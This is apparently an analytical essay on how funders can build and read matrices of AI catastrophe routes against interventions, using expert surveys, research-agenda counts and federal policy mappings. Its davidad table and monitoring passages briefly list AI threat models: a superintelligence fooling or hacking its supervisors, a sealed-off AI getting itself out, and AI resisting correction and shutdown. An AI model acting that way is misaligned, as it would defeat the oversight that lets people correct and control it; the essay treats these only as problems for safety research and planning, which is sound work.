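$$c = 1 - \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

To justify such a number, a planner needs estimates of both probabilities for the same event over the same period, and a description of the intervention precise enough that everyone understands it the same way.

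Saeri and colleagues meet the first requirement but not the second. Their experts gave each risk's probability of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under two scenarios, business as usual and "pragmatic mitigations". For four of the risks, the estimates imply these cuts:

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Implied cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
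| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

None of these numbers can go in a single cell, because "pragmatic mitigations" means whatever cost-effective efforts each expert had in mind. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would sway the answers. They admit that experts may have imagined different policies. The numbers are closer to one entry for a whole row. They do suggest that experts expect ordinary efforts to help a good deal but still leave a large risk.

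A study of biological risk comes closer to providing what belongs in a cell. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the forecasts were for 2028, and participants also estimated the risk under several mitigation scenarios. A planner could convert each mitigation estimate into a reduction in risk for the pandemic row, assuming the models gain those abilities.

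These are still opinions, but we can test how well the people who hold them forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial that measured whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology, which is some reason to include generalists on a panel. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak, and the estimates moved closer together. This doesn't show that the new estimates are right, because the trial measured laboratory skill, not the frequency of epidemics.

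The same forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in skill, an outbreak would be about twice as likely. By their estimate, a safeguard that removed that whole improvement would roughly halve the probability, whereas a planner who looked only at the laboratory result might have entered an 80% reduction.

For research that hasn't succeeded yet, the cut also depends on whether it will. Let $s$ be the probability that the research succeeds, $a$ the probability that people adopt the result if it does, and $e$ the cut in the route's probability if they adopt it. If the work does nothing otherwise, the expected cut is

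$$c = s \times a \times e.$$

An alignment method might cut the probability of takeover by 60% if it worked and were adopted. If it has a 20% chance of working and a 50% chance of adoption, the expected cut is 6%. A measure already in use that cuts the probability of a route by 10% provides more protection, even though 60% looks far better in a table that leaves out those conditions.

The formula can also easily produce false precision. Suppose the planner thinks that $s$ is between 10% and 50%, $a$ between 30% and 80%, and $e$ between 20% and 60%. Multiplying the midpoints gives 6.6%, but multiplying the low ends gives 0.6% and the high ends 24%, a fortyfold difference. Someone who sees "6.6%" in a cell will assume that the planner could tell it apart from 5% or 8%. The matrix in the Longterm Wiki, an AI-assisted reference work, has this problem because it gives precise percentages with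 little support. It is better to write the range and say whose estimate it is, even though the table will look untidy.

### The invented matrix with fuller entries

The planner in the example now replaces each of the six ticks with an estimate of the percentage by which the intervention would reduce the probability of the route. All the numbers are invented.

| Route and intervention | As deployed today | If it succeeds and people adopt it | What the cut depends on |
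|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover: alignment training | 0–20% | 30–80% | Training changes what a system aims for, not only how it behaves in tests |
| Takeover: monitoring | 5–20% | 20–50% | Monitors can follow the system's reasoning, and someone acts on a warning |
| Pandemic: monitoring | 2–10% | 10–40% | The attacker uses a model that someone monitors |
| Pandemic: biosecurity | 5–20% | 30–60% | DNA suppliers screen their orders, and health agencies respond to early signs |
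| Power seizure: checks on concentrated power | 0–10% | 10–50% | The people under the checks don't control the courts or the police |
| Gradual loss: research | 0% | 0–30% | Somebody turns the findings into policy |

The last column helps the planner start listing failure modes. The other two columns change the row totals. With ticks, the totals were 2 for takeover, 2 for pandemic, 1 for power seizure and 1 for gradual loss. If the planner counts only the entries whose whole range is above zero, the totals are 1, 2, 0 and 0 as deployed today, and 2, 2, 1 and 0 if everything succeeds. Gradual loss stays at 0 because even successful research on it may not lead to anything that helps.

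Gradual loss therefore looks worse than it did with one tick. It is still unclear whether this route deserves the next grant, because a range that starts at zero may mean the work is hopeless or that nobody has tried very hard.

### Entries that expire

A correct entry can become outdated within months. In 2025, a planner with a column for company pledges could reasonably have entered that pledges, as then deployed, gave some protection against takeover. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). By March the entry was out of date, although neither the route nor the column had changed.

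Technical entries can go out of date in the same way. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. In the invented matrix, the cut for monitoring against takeover depends on being able to follow a system's reasoning, so the planner might lower the entry as deployed today from 5–20% to 0–15%. No entry in the takeover row would then be wholly above zero. The entry for monitoring against the pandemic might need little change, because a monitor can also check the user's requests and the model's answers.

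Expert opinions also become outdated. The experts in the survey by Uuk and colleagues had in mind models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which are now more than two years old. One thought careful selection of training data might work better for models of the next two years than for more advanced ones. Those two years ended in the summer of 2026, so a planner who used that comment to fill a cell should review the entry.

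Each entry should carry a date and a note of what would make it worth rechecking. For a company pledge, that would be a new version of the policy, and for a claim about monitoring, the release of a new model. Entries for DNA screening probably need rechecking less often, but they could change if a law lapsed or attackers found it easy to make DNA themselves.

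## Reading the gaps in existing matrices

The emptiest row in a completed matrix isn't necessarily the one to fund. Two published tables are useful for practicing how to read such gaps, because both have nearly empty rows and their compilers explain how they made them. Both measure attention coverage. One tabulates research agendas against obstacles to alignment, and the other tabulates US federal documents against types of AI risk.

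### Research agendas against obstacles

The first table, in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), lists problems and the number of agendas that would affect each one if they succeeded. The problems come from a researcher known as davidad, whose *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) explains how his own plan, Safeguarded AI, would deal with each one. Under that plan, a very capable AI stays sealed off and proposes ways of doing limited tasks. People write a formal specification of the catastrophes to avoid, and software checks a proof that a proposal meets the specification before anyone carries the proposal out.

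His answers are useful for reading the counts, because they indicate what kind of work each problem calls for:

| Problem | davidad's answer | Agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Goals learned in training do not carry over to new situations | Use proofs as well as tests | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool its human supervisors | Audit formal specifications instead of relying on human feedback | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | Start by specifying the absence of catastrophe | 24 |
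| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | Run it on formally verified software | 13 |
| Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to seek power and preserve itself | Set limited tasks and penalise side effects | 8 |
| A sealed-off AI might get itself out | Limit what it can output and who can reach the hardware | 8 |
| AI systems tend to resist correction and shutdown | Build in a shutdown timer | 6 |
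| The way people prevent catastrophe should be fair | Have all the parties bargain | 4 |
| Humans cannot bargain as equals with superintelligences over values | Keep the AI sealed off and ask only for limited plans | 3 |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | Do not rely on them | 3 |
| Someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first | Limit computing power worldwide and monitor it | 3 |
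| Preventing catastrophe may require dangerous AI capabilities | Negotiate their use internationally | 1 |
| Plans that prevent catastrophe may be too complex to understand | Check the specification instead of the plan | 0 |

The counts add up to 128, and the top three rows account for 79 of that total, or 62%. The total is higher than the number of agendas in the review, about 70, because one agenda can have several labels.

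These rows are obstacles to alignment, not whole routes to catastrophe, so nearly all of them would fit inside the takeover row of the invented matrix. None is about pandemics or the gradual loss of human influence.

A gap among obstacles also differs from a gap among routes, because a good plan may avoid some obstacles altogether. For example, davidad's answer to the problem of humanlike minds is to use something else, which hardly calls for its own research agenda. If people had to clear every obstacle to prevent a takeover, though, 29 agendas on one problem could not make up for none on another.

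The smallest counts are the least reliable. A researcher in *shallow review of technical ai safety 2024* asked the compilers to remove the label about bargaining with superintelligences, because the work was meant to help people understand the problems, not to solve most of them. One correction like this would change a count of 3 by a third, but a count of 29 by about 3%.

The labels also don't reflect the size of an agenda. In the 2024 edition, the bargaining label applied both to an agenda with the equivalent of half a full-time researcher and to the UK AI Safety Institute, which had between 10 and 50 full-time researchers.

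### Federal documents against risks

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, checked 684 US federal documents against the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy. The documents come from AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They include bills, laws and executive orders, and all had their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

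For each risk, a document scores 1 if it does not mention the risk at all. It scores 2 for a brief mention, no more than a few sentences, without specific measures. It scores 3, or "good coverage", if it sets out measures with clear procedures, which typically takes at least a paragraph. Hung and colleagues then work out two figures for each risk:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{\text{documents that mention the risk}}{684}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\text{documents with good coverage}}{\text{documents that mention the risk}}.$$

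These are the results for eleven of the 24 risks:

| Risk | Mentions | Breadth | Good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 | 40% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 | 16% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% |
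| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9% | 16 | 25% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
| Power centralization | 21 | 3% | 1 | 5% |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks (from AI systems interacting) | 9 | 1% | 1 | 11% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | n/a |

Breadth and depth can give quite different impressions. About three times as many documents mention security vulnerabilities as mention weapons and cyberattacks, but only about one and a half times as many have good coverage. Depth means very little for the rows with the fewest documents. Multi-agent risks have a depth of 11% because of a single document, and one more with good coverage would roughly double it.

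Hung and colleagues count proposed and enacted documents together, so a failed bill counts as much as a law in force. They accept that they are mainly measuring attention. They also give every document the same weight. One of the 684 documents is a section of a flood-forecasting act about a research fellowship programme at the National Weather Service, and it counts as much as a major executive order.

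The rubric can also miss protection, because a document scores above 1 only if it addresses the risk itself. A law that protected whistleblowers at AI companies might make a takeover less likely, but it would add nothing to the row for AI pursuing its own goals unless it mentioned that danger.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, scored the documents. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents are too few to test the rare categories. At the rate in the table, they would contain, on average, a total of 0.08 mentions of multi-agent risks. If the model wrongly found a mention in 1% of the 684 documents, it would add about 7 false mentions to a row. That would have little effect on a row of 332 but would make up most of a row of 9.

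The MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the scores for a larger set of about 1,000 AGORA documents, warns that the model tends to overstate coverage when a document contains governance-related language. Missed coverage therefore probably doesn't explain the thin rows. The warning matters more for governance failure, the risk with the most good coverage in the federal table. According to a note in the repository's *AI Governance Map*, the model's scores for this category are not reliable enough to show that it is among the most covered.

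Hung and colleagues also compare attention with need, and their formula is worth a look because it produces gaps almost automatically. The 272 experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues had rated how vulnerable each of 14 economic sectors is to each risk, from 1 to 5. For a given risk and sector, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v-1}{4} - s,$$

where $v$ is the vulnerability rating and $s$ is the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. A sector with a middling rating of 3 therefore has a gap unless at least half of the documents on that risk mention it, and many bills concern only one or two sectors. Hung and colleagues point out that most gaps are positive "by construction" and that the results are only good for ranking sectors.

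Hung and colleagues score each sector by squaring its 24 gaps, averaging them and taking the square root. Squaring removes the minus signs, so a sector with far more attention than it needs would score as badly as one with far too little. The AI welfare row also adds to every sector's score because no document mentions it. As a check, they also report the results without that row.

### Why a row may be empty

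A planner can ask six questions about an empty row, roughly in order of how cheap they are to answer:

1. Did the compilers leave this kind of work out on purpose?
2. Does something outside the table already cover the route?
3. Do people avoid it because they see no way to make progress?
4. Do people doubt that the danger is real?
5. Is the work hard to do, or hard to publish?
6. Is the route neglected, so that people could do useful work on it but don't?

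More than one answer can be yes.

The description of the method is usually enough to answer the first question. The review covers only technical work, and its *Methodology* page also excludes legislation and highly secure data centres. This largely explains the count of 3 for "someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first". davidad's original wording adds "possibly by stealing it from you", and his answer is worldwide limits on computing power, enforced by monitoring. In a comment under the list, he also includes the misuse of superintelligence in this problem. Most of the work that could receive this label is therefore about policy, security or misuse, which the compilers did not set out to collect.

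Other thin rows probably have the same explanation. The 2024 edition noted that the problem of overly complex plans did not appear because it was largely out of scope, and that the need for dangerous capabilities, someone else deploying first, and fairness appeared only rarely, with "large error bars". In 2025, these four rows have 0, 1, 3 and 4 labels, and only two other rows have fewer than five. One commenter on the 2024 edition described their own research on collective intelligence as not really technical AI safety, although it was aimed directly at fairness and at someone else deploying first.

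Finance illustrates the second question. When Hung and colleagues compare vulnerability with breadth, finance has the largest gap of any sector. Its median vulnerability rating is 5, the maximum, for 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 20% of the documents that cover fraud and scams mention finance. But finance is already heavily regulated, and AGORA typically leaves out generally applicable laws, such as the fraud laws that would still apply to a bank that used AI to defraud its customers.

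Laws on biological weapons, competition and elections would be missing for the same reason unless they dealt with AI specifically. Searching for "artificial intelligence" would not find them, so the planner would have to ask a lawyer about the route. Even if such laws exist, the gap may be partly real. Hung and colleagues think finance still deserves attention, because older rules may not deal with problems such as decisions that nobody can explain.

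An empty row can also mean that people have looked at a problem and given up. The review has a "graveyard" of inactive agendas, and a reader would probably learn more from the researchers behind them than from the counts. Similarly, Hung and colleagues suggest that coverage of socioeconomic risks is thin because the many people involved find it hard to agree on questions of values and distribution. More money would do little to fill a row like this without a new idea.

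The row with no labels is a harder case. If a plan is too complex for anyone to understand, explaining it may look hopeless, so davidad proposes checking its specification instead, which is usually much simpler than the plan itself. The 2025 review includes an agenda on AI with formal guarantees, which is close to this proposal but was not given this label. The zero may therefore partly reflect how the agendas were labelled.

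Disagreement about what is dangerous can also leave a row empty. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how things might go wrong. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected and concluded that the field was more divided than outsiders might think.

Disbelief is also a plausible reason why none of the 684 federal documents mentions AI welfare, since legislators are unlikely to protect AI systems they think cannot suffer. Counting documents cannot show whether the doubters are right, so a planner has to assess the arguments and give the row little weight if they agree with the doubters.

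The fifth question is about work that isn't public, or that nobody can do. The 2025 review says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things people can already write papers about. It uses only public information, so it misses whatever AI companies keep private. Hung and colleagues note that some national security documents may be classified. These could easily include a government's plans for dealing with an AI-made pathogen, and an official might be able to confirm that such plans exist without describing them.

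Other work is impossible to do ethically. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, gives the example of radicalising content, which researchers cannot show to children to observe the effects. They also cannot start a pandemic to test a defence. Researchers have to rely on substitutes such as simulations and laboratory tests, so the row may stay sparse even if many people care about the problem.

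If the first five answers are all no, the row is probably neglected, but positive evidence would strengthen the case, such as a qualified person with a concrete proposal and no funding. Multi-agent risks might be neglected. Experts consider several sectors highly vulnerable to them, but only 9 federal documents mention them. However, Hung and colleagues describe these risks as new and highly technical, and point out that the rules on who is accountable when AI agents cause harm are still undeveloped. Legislators may be neglecting the problem, or it may be too early for them to write sensible rules.

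### Why a row may be crowded

Crowded rows need checking too. The row for goals that do not carry over to new situations lists 29 agendas, which may mean that the problem is hard or that many researchers are repeating each other's work. The row is also so broad that almost any work on making AI behave more reliably could fit in it.

davidad gives a reason to think this problem is hard. Tests cover only some of the situations that an AI system might face, so they cannot rule out failure in the others. For that, he argues, people need a proof that covers every situation, though in practice it would only put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. If he is right, then 29 agendas that all tested more cases would still leave the problem unsolved.

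A commenter doubted that such proofs were feasible even in principle, because a realistic model of the world would have too many possible states to check. davidad replied that he did not expect existing methods to scale well either, but that AI could help find the proofs. He thought the hard part was building a good enough framework for modelling the world. A planner who agrees with him would want to know how many of the 29 agendas help build that framework.

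Several attempts at one problem are worthwhile if they can succeed separately. If 29 agendas each had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$1 - 0.97^{29} \approx 59\%.$$

If the agendas all depended on one idea with a 3% chance of being right, the figure would be at most 3%. The planner can get a rough sense of which case is closer by listing the main assumption behind each agenda and counting the different ones.

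The federal documents in the row for security vulnerabilities probably repeat one another a good deal. Hung and colleagues describe documents that require a roadmap for addressing these vulnerabilities but give no criteria for judging it. Others may call for departments to coordinate without making any of them responsible. Another such document would raise the count without making any AI system safer.

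Competitive dynamics has 251 mentions, but only 16% of them have good coverage. Because the model tends to overstate coverage, a sample is worth reading to see how many documents treat an AI race as a danger and how many simply call for the United States to win it.

### Which gaps appear in both tables

A gap that appears in several tables is more convincing than a gap in just one, provided the tables are independent. CSET, the MIT AI Risk Repository, and Hung and colleagues all find few documents on AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort. But all three used documents from AGORA and scores from a language model, so their agreement provides little more evidence than one table would.

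*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) provides a more independent check, because its counts show how often various safety risks come up in research papers. The invented matrix's four routes correspond roughly to these entries:

| Route | Research agendas, by obstacle | Federal documents | Research papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Most of the 128 labels | AI pursuing its own goals: 38 mentions, 10 with good coverage | Risks from instrumental goals (goals such as power that help with almost any other goal): 120 |
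| AI-enabled pandemic | No row | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm: 112 mentions, 48 with good coverage | Design of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons: 21 |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Fairness: 4 labels | Power centralization: 21 mentions, 1 with good coverage | Political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups: 20 |
| Gradual loss of human influence | No row | Loss of human agency: 64 mentions, 16 with good coverage | Accumulative systemic risks: 114 |

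Power seizure has a low count in every column. Each low count may have an explanation other than neglect. The research table omits policy, Hung and colleagues left out most general law, and people who study coups may not publish where AI safety researchers do. Some of the tools that a small group might use also get more attention in federal documents, where the risk of disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale has 130 mentions, 50 of them with good coverage. But dismissing all three low counts would require all three explanations to hold, so power seizure is the best candidate for a real gap.

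AI takeover is different, because researchers have given it a great deal of attention and federal authorities very little. In a matrix with columns for alignment research and federal law, the AI takeover row would be well filled in the first column and nearly empty in the second, so the gap is in one cell rather than the whole row.

Company policies may fill part of it. For *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, one person scored 21 governance instruments against 29 types of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for measures with enforcement. The average score was only 0.64, and companies' own rules had the strongest coverage of risks from the most advanced AI. A company can change those rules when it likes, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pledge.

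The gap for "someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first" seems to appear only in the research table, where the problem has 3 labels. Competitive dynamics, the nearest federal category, is among the four risks that federal documents mention most often. A search for technical alignment research is therefore a poor way to find out who is working on the problem, though many of the federal mentions are shallow and don't show that anyone has dealt with it.

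The pandemic row looks thin in the research papers for a similar reason, since many people who work on disease outbreaks publish as biologists or public health researchers. In the federal table, the weapons and cyberattacks category has one of the highest depths of any risk, but it is so broad that a planner would have to read the 48 documents with good coverage to learn how many deal with pathogens.

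The evidence on gradual loss of influence is mixed. Many of the 114 papers on "accumulative systemic risks" may have nothing to do with people losing their say over events. Government documents cover the economic part least. Only 16 of the 684 documents mention the devaluation of human effort, and none covers it well. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* also found economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed, though it covers some of the same material and relies on one person's scores.

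davidad's list has no row for multi-agent risks, so the research table could not show a gap there even if one existed. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) does have such a category, and its compilers found no papers specifically about multi-agent safety from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The 2025 review has a new section for multi-agent work. Researchers therefore seem to have begun filling this gap, while the federal documents up to January 2026 still have only one with good coverage.

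The published tables support the invented matrix's gap on power seizure more strongly than its gap on gradual loss of influence. Before funding work on power seizure, the planner should still ask a constitutional lawyer which existing laws would stop a small group from using AI to take power, because neither of the two main tables would include most of those laws.

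## Weighting routes by probability and severity

The published tables suggest that people have neglected power seizure. Whether it should get the next grant also depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be, and how much of it the grant could prevent. A planner who funds the rows with the fewest ticks is implicitly assuming that every route is equally probable and severe and that every ticked intervention is equally effective, which few people would defend if they had to write it down.

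### A formula for the value of an intervention

Let $p_i$ be the probability of route $i$ over some fixed period, $s_i$ its severity, and $c_{ij}$ the fraction of that risk that intervention $j$ removes. The value of the intervention is

$$V_j = \sum_i p_i \, s_i \, c_{ij}.$$

The probability should already account for existing defences, because a funder wants to know what more money would add. The fraction an intervention removes can include effects on severity, so a vaccine stockpile that halved the deaths from a pandemic without making a pandemic less likely would count as removing 50%. The fraction is negative if the intervention makes a route worse.

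Suppose the planner gives takeover a probability of 10%, the pandemic 5%, power seizure 4% and gradual loss 1%, and gives all four a severity of 1. The values are then in percentage points of catastrophe. The planner also needs a single cut for each tick, which assumes that the work succeeds and people adopt it. The cuts used here are invented, but all except one lie within the ranges in the earlier table. Research on gradual loss gets 50%, above its range's maximum of 30%, to deliberately favor the thinnest row.

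| Intervention | What it removes | Value in points |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | 30% of takeover | 3.0 |
| Monitoring of deployed AI | 30% of takeover and 20% of the pandemic | 4.0 |
| Biosecurity | 50% of the pandemic | 2.5 |
| Checks on concentrated power | 40% of power seizure | 1.6 |
| Research on gradual loss of influence | 50% of gradual loss | 0.5 |

Funding the two thinnest rows, power seizure and gradual loss, removes 2.1 points. Alignment training and biosecurity together remove 5.5, although both of them go to rows that already had two ticks. (Adding the values works here because the interventions in each pair act on different routes. Alignment training and monitoring both act on takeover, so their combined value is less straightforward.)

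The product of probability and severity also limits the value of work on any row of the matrix. Even research that eliminated gradual loss altogether would be worth only 1 point, less than the checks on power. If the planner believes the 1% estimate, that row can't be the best place for a large grant, however neglected it is.

The ranking is sensitive to some of the numbers, though. Checks on power are worth 0.4 times the probability of power seizure, so if everything else stays the same, they overtake monitoring once that probability exceeds 10%, which is the probability the planner gave to takeover. Reasonable people disagree about whether a small group or a hostile AI is more likely to seize control, and those who think a small group is more likely should rank the checks first.

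Treating all routes as equally severe is convenient but rather odd. Suppose the planner expects that humanity would recover from most pandemics but never from a takeover, and so lowers the pandemic's severity to 0.2. Biosecurity's score falls from 2.5 points to 0.5, while monitoring's falls only from 4.0 to 3.2. The choice of a number like 0.2 depends partly on values, so no survey can settle it. A planner who cares mainly about people alive today might compare deaths, while one who cares as much about later generations would give far more weight to anything permanent.

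### What 272 experts expected by 2030

The most detailed published probabilities available to planners are probably those from the survey by Saeri and colleagues. It was a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. The results came out in June 2026.

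The experts rated only the risks they felt qualified to judge. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. The chance of catastrophe is the average number of points the experts gave that level. They did this for two scenarios, business as usual and pragmatic mitigations.

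| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | About 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | About 9 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | About 7 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | About 10 |

The intervals, which are for business as usual, indicate how much the average might have changed with a different group of similar experts. They leave out the much larger uncertainty about whether such experts are right. Even without that uncertainty, a planner has little basis for ranking these four risks, because any figure from 17% to 21% lies inside all four intervals.

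The estimates are high partly because the threshold for a catastrophe is fairly low. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. A planner who took the probability of a pandemic from the Delphi study and the probability of a takeover from a tournament would be comparing events of very different sizes. The probability and severity in each row have to describe the same event.

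The top severity level is also very wide, running from a loss of $100 billion to a threat to humanity's existence. Environmental harm still had a 12% chance of catastrophe with mitigations, the same as weapons and cyberattacks, but few planners would consider a typical catastrophe of each kind equally bad. Saeri and colleagues concede that the examples at each level may not be equally severe, and that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

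Their average severity scores don't solve this problem, because the five highest-scoring risks all lie between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The scores also don't suit the formula, which counts a severity of 4 as twice as bad as a severity of 2. On this scale, level 2 involves injuries but no deaths, while level 4 can involve up to a million deaths.

A planner also cannot copy the percentages into the invented matrix. The weapons and cyberattacks category covers much more than pandemics. The definition of power centralisation mentions the unequal distribution of benefits, so an expert could have been thinking of a few enormous companies rather than a coup. Competitive dynamics are an amplifier, so they should not have a row. A five-year horizon suits a pandemic better than a gradual loss of influence, which could take decades.

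The experts may also have overestimated the risks. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. If every row is too high by the same factor, the ranking of interventions doesn't change, because the formula multiplies every value by that factor. Uneven overestimates could change the ranking, and they are quite possible here because each risk had its own set of raters, from 68 who claimed expertise in competitive dynamics to 120 for dangerous capabilities.

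All the experts could choose from all 24 risks when asked for their three greatest concerns, so their answers give a partial check on the ratings. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, named by 26.8%, and power centralisation came second, named by 23.5%. The high rating for power centralisation therefore doesn't come only from people who specialise in it.

### Severe risks that get little attention

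The federal documents give a very different impression of power centralisation. Only 21 of the 684 mention it, and one covers it well, whereas each of the other three risks in the table appears in more than 100. (The count of 112 for weapons and cyberattacks needs checking, because an appendix in the study by Hung and colleagues swaps the descriptions of weapons and fraud. If the labels are wrong and the descriptions are right, the weapons count is 160.)

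The mismatch is good evidence that federal writing about AI does not follow expert opinion on severity. It does not show that the United States has no defences against concentrated power, since the count leaves out most general law. It also leaves open whether another AI law would help, because some of the danger may come from governments themselves, and a government that wanted to use AI to stay in power would be unlikely to outlaw that use.

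Companies' public documents show a similar pattern. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked at 200 of the world's largest listed companies and recorded which of the same 24 risks they acknowledged. They found no correlation between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it (coefficient −0.16, interval −0.54 to 0.28). Among the largest 100 companies, none acknowledged power centralisation or competitive dynamics and only four acknowledged dangerous capabilities, but 35 acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks.

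Self-interest could explain much of that. A company can easily be the victim of a cyberattack, so it has good reason to warn its shareholders, but those shareholders may benefit if AI concentrates wealth and power in a few large companies. A company's list of risks therefore mostly reflects harm to the company, while a coverage matrix needs weights for harm to everyone. Silence is also weak evidence of inaction, since companies may deal with a risk without publishing anything about it. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers because they are not publicly listed.

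### The reducible part of a risk

The part of a risk that funders could remove may matter more than its total, because they can only pay for reductions. Suppose one route has a probability of 20% and the best available programme would remove a hundredth of it, while another has a probability of 2% and a programme would remove half. The first programme would reduce risk by 0.2 percentage points and the second by 1.0. Ranking the routes by probability would direct funding to the first, where it would achieve the smaller reduction.

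The Delphi results show a milder version of this. Competitive dynamics has the lowest total of the four risks in the table, but experts expected mitigations to reduce it by about 10 points, as much as for dangerous capabilities. They expected mitigations to reduce power centralisation by only about 7 points. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

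The size of those reductions is not a reliable guide to what to fund. Saeri and colleagues give three reasons why experts might expect a larger drop in one risk than in another: the risk may be easier to reduce, people may already be reducing it, or it may have started higher and had further to fall. In the second case, a funder would add little by supporting work that will happen anyway. The survey also did not cover which mitigations would work or what they would cost.

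Saeri and colleagues suggest that a catastrophic risk that seems impossible to mitigate might call for more drastic measures, such as limiting the deployment of AI or halting development of the most advanced systems. If the matrix shows that existing interventions can reduce only a small part of a risk, that may just mean nobody has had a good idea yet. In that case, a modest research grant to find a better intervention would make more sense than a large grant for the existing one.

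### Looking beyond loss of control

A May 2023 estimate supports spreading attention across several rows. It comes from *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The entrants thought Open Philanthropy concentrated on misaligned AI seeking power. They estimated that if anyone developed artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, humanity would have about a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe through losing control of it, but about a 12% chance of one related to AGI in any way. They defined AGI as AI that can do any economically valuable mental task as well as a human professional.

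The entrants began with forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its users gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that if a global catastrophe occurred, AI would be the cause. Multiplying these gives about 17%. The entrants divided that by 65%, their figure for the chance of AGI by 2070, and got 26%.

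They then divided the 26% among sixteen scenarios, according to how intense competition was, how fast AI improved, whether one AI system or several dominated, and whether the systems were aligned. For each scenario, they guessed how often the catastrophe would involve a loss of control and how often humanity could recover. The totals were as follows, with small differences due to rounding:

| | Loss of control | Other AGI-related catastrophes | Total |
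|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity cannot recover | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity can recover | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The results in the table depend on the severity weights. The other kinds of catastrophe are nearly twice as large a problem as loss of control if all catastrophes count equally, but the two are about equal if only permanent ones count.

The 26% is probably too high, even if the forecasts behind it were right. Dividing by the chance of AGI by 2070 assumes that every AI catastrophe before 2100 would happen in a world that had AGI by 2070, but some might happen without AGI or with AGI that arrived later. But correcting this would shrink both columns together. The entrants pointed out that changing the 26% would not alter their main recommendation, that Open Philanthropy look at engineered pandemics and nuclear war made more likely by AI.

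The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The entrants judged competition between AI companies partly by ChatGPT's lead over its rivals, which was then half a year, and the Metaculus forecasts are more than three years old. The entrants also used only single numbers, so they could not say how uncertain their estimate was, and they warned that using ranges might overturn the result.

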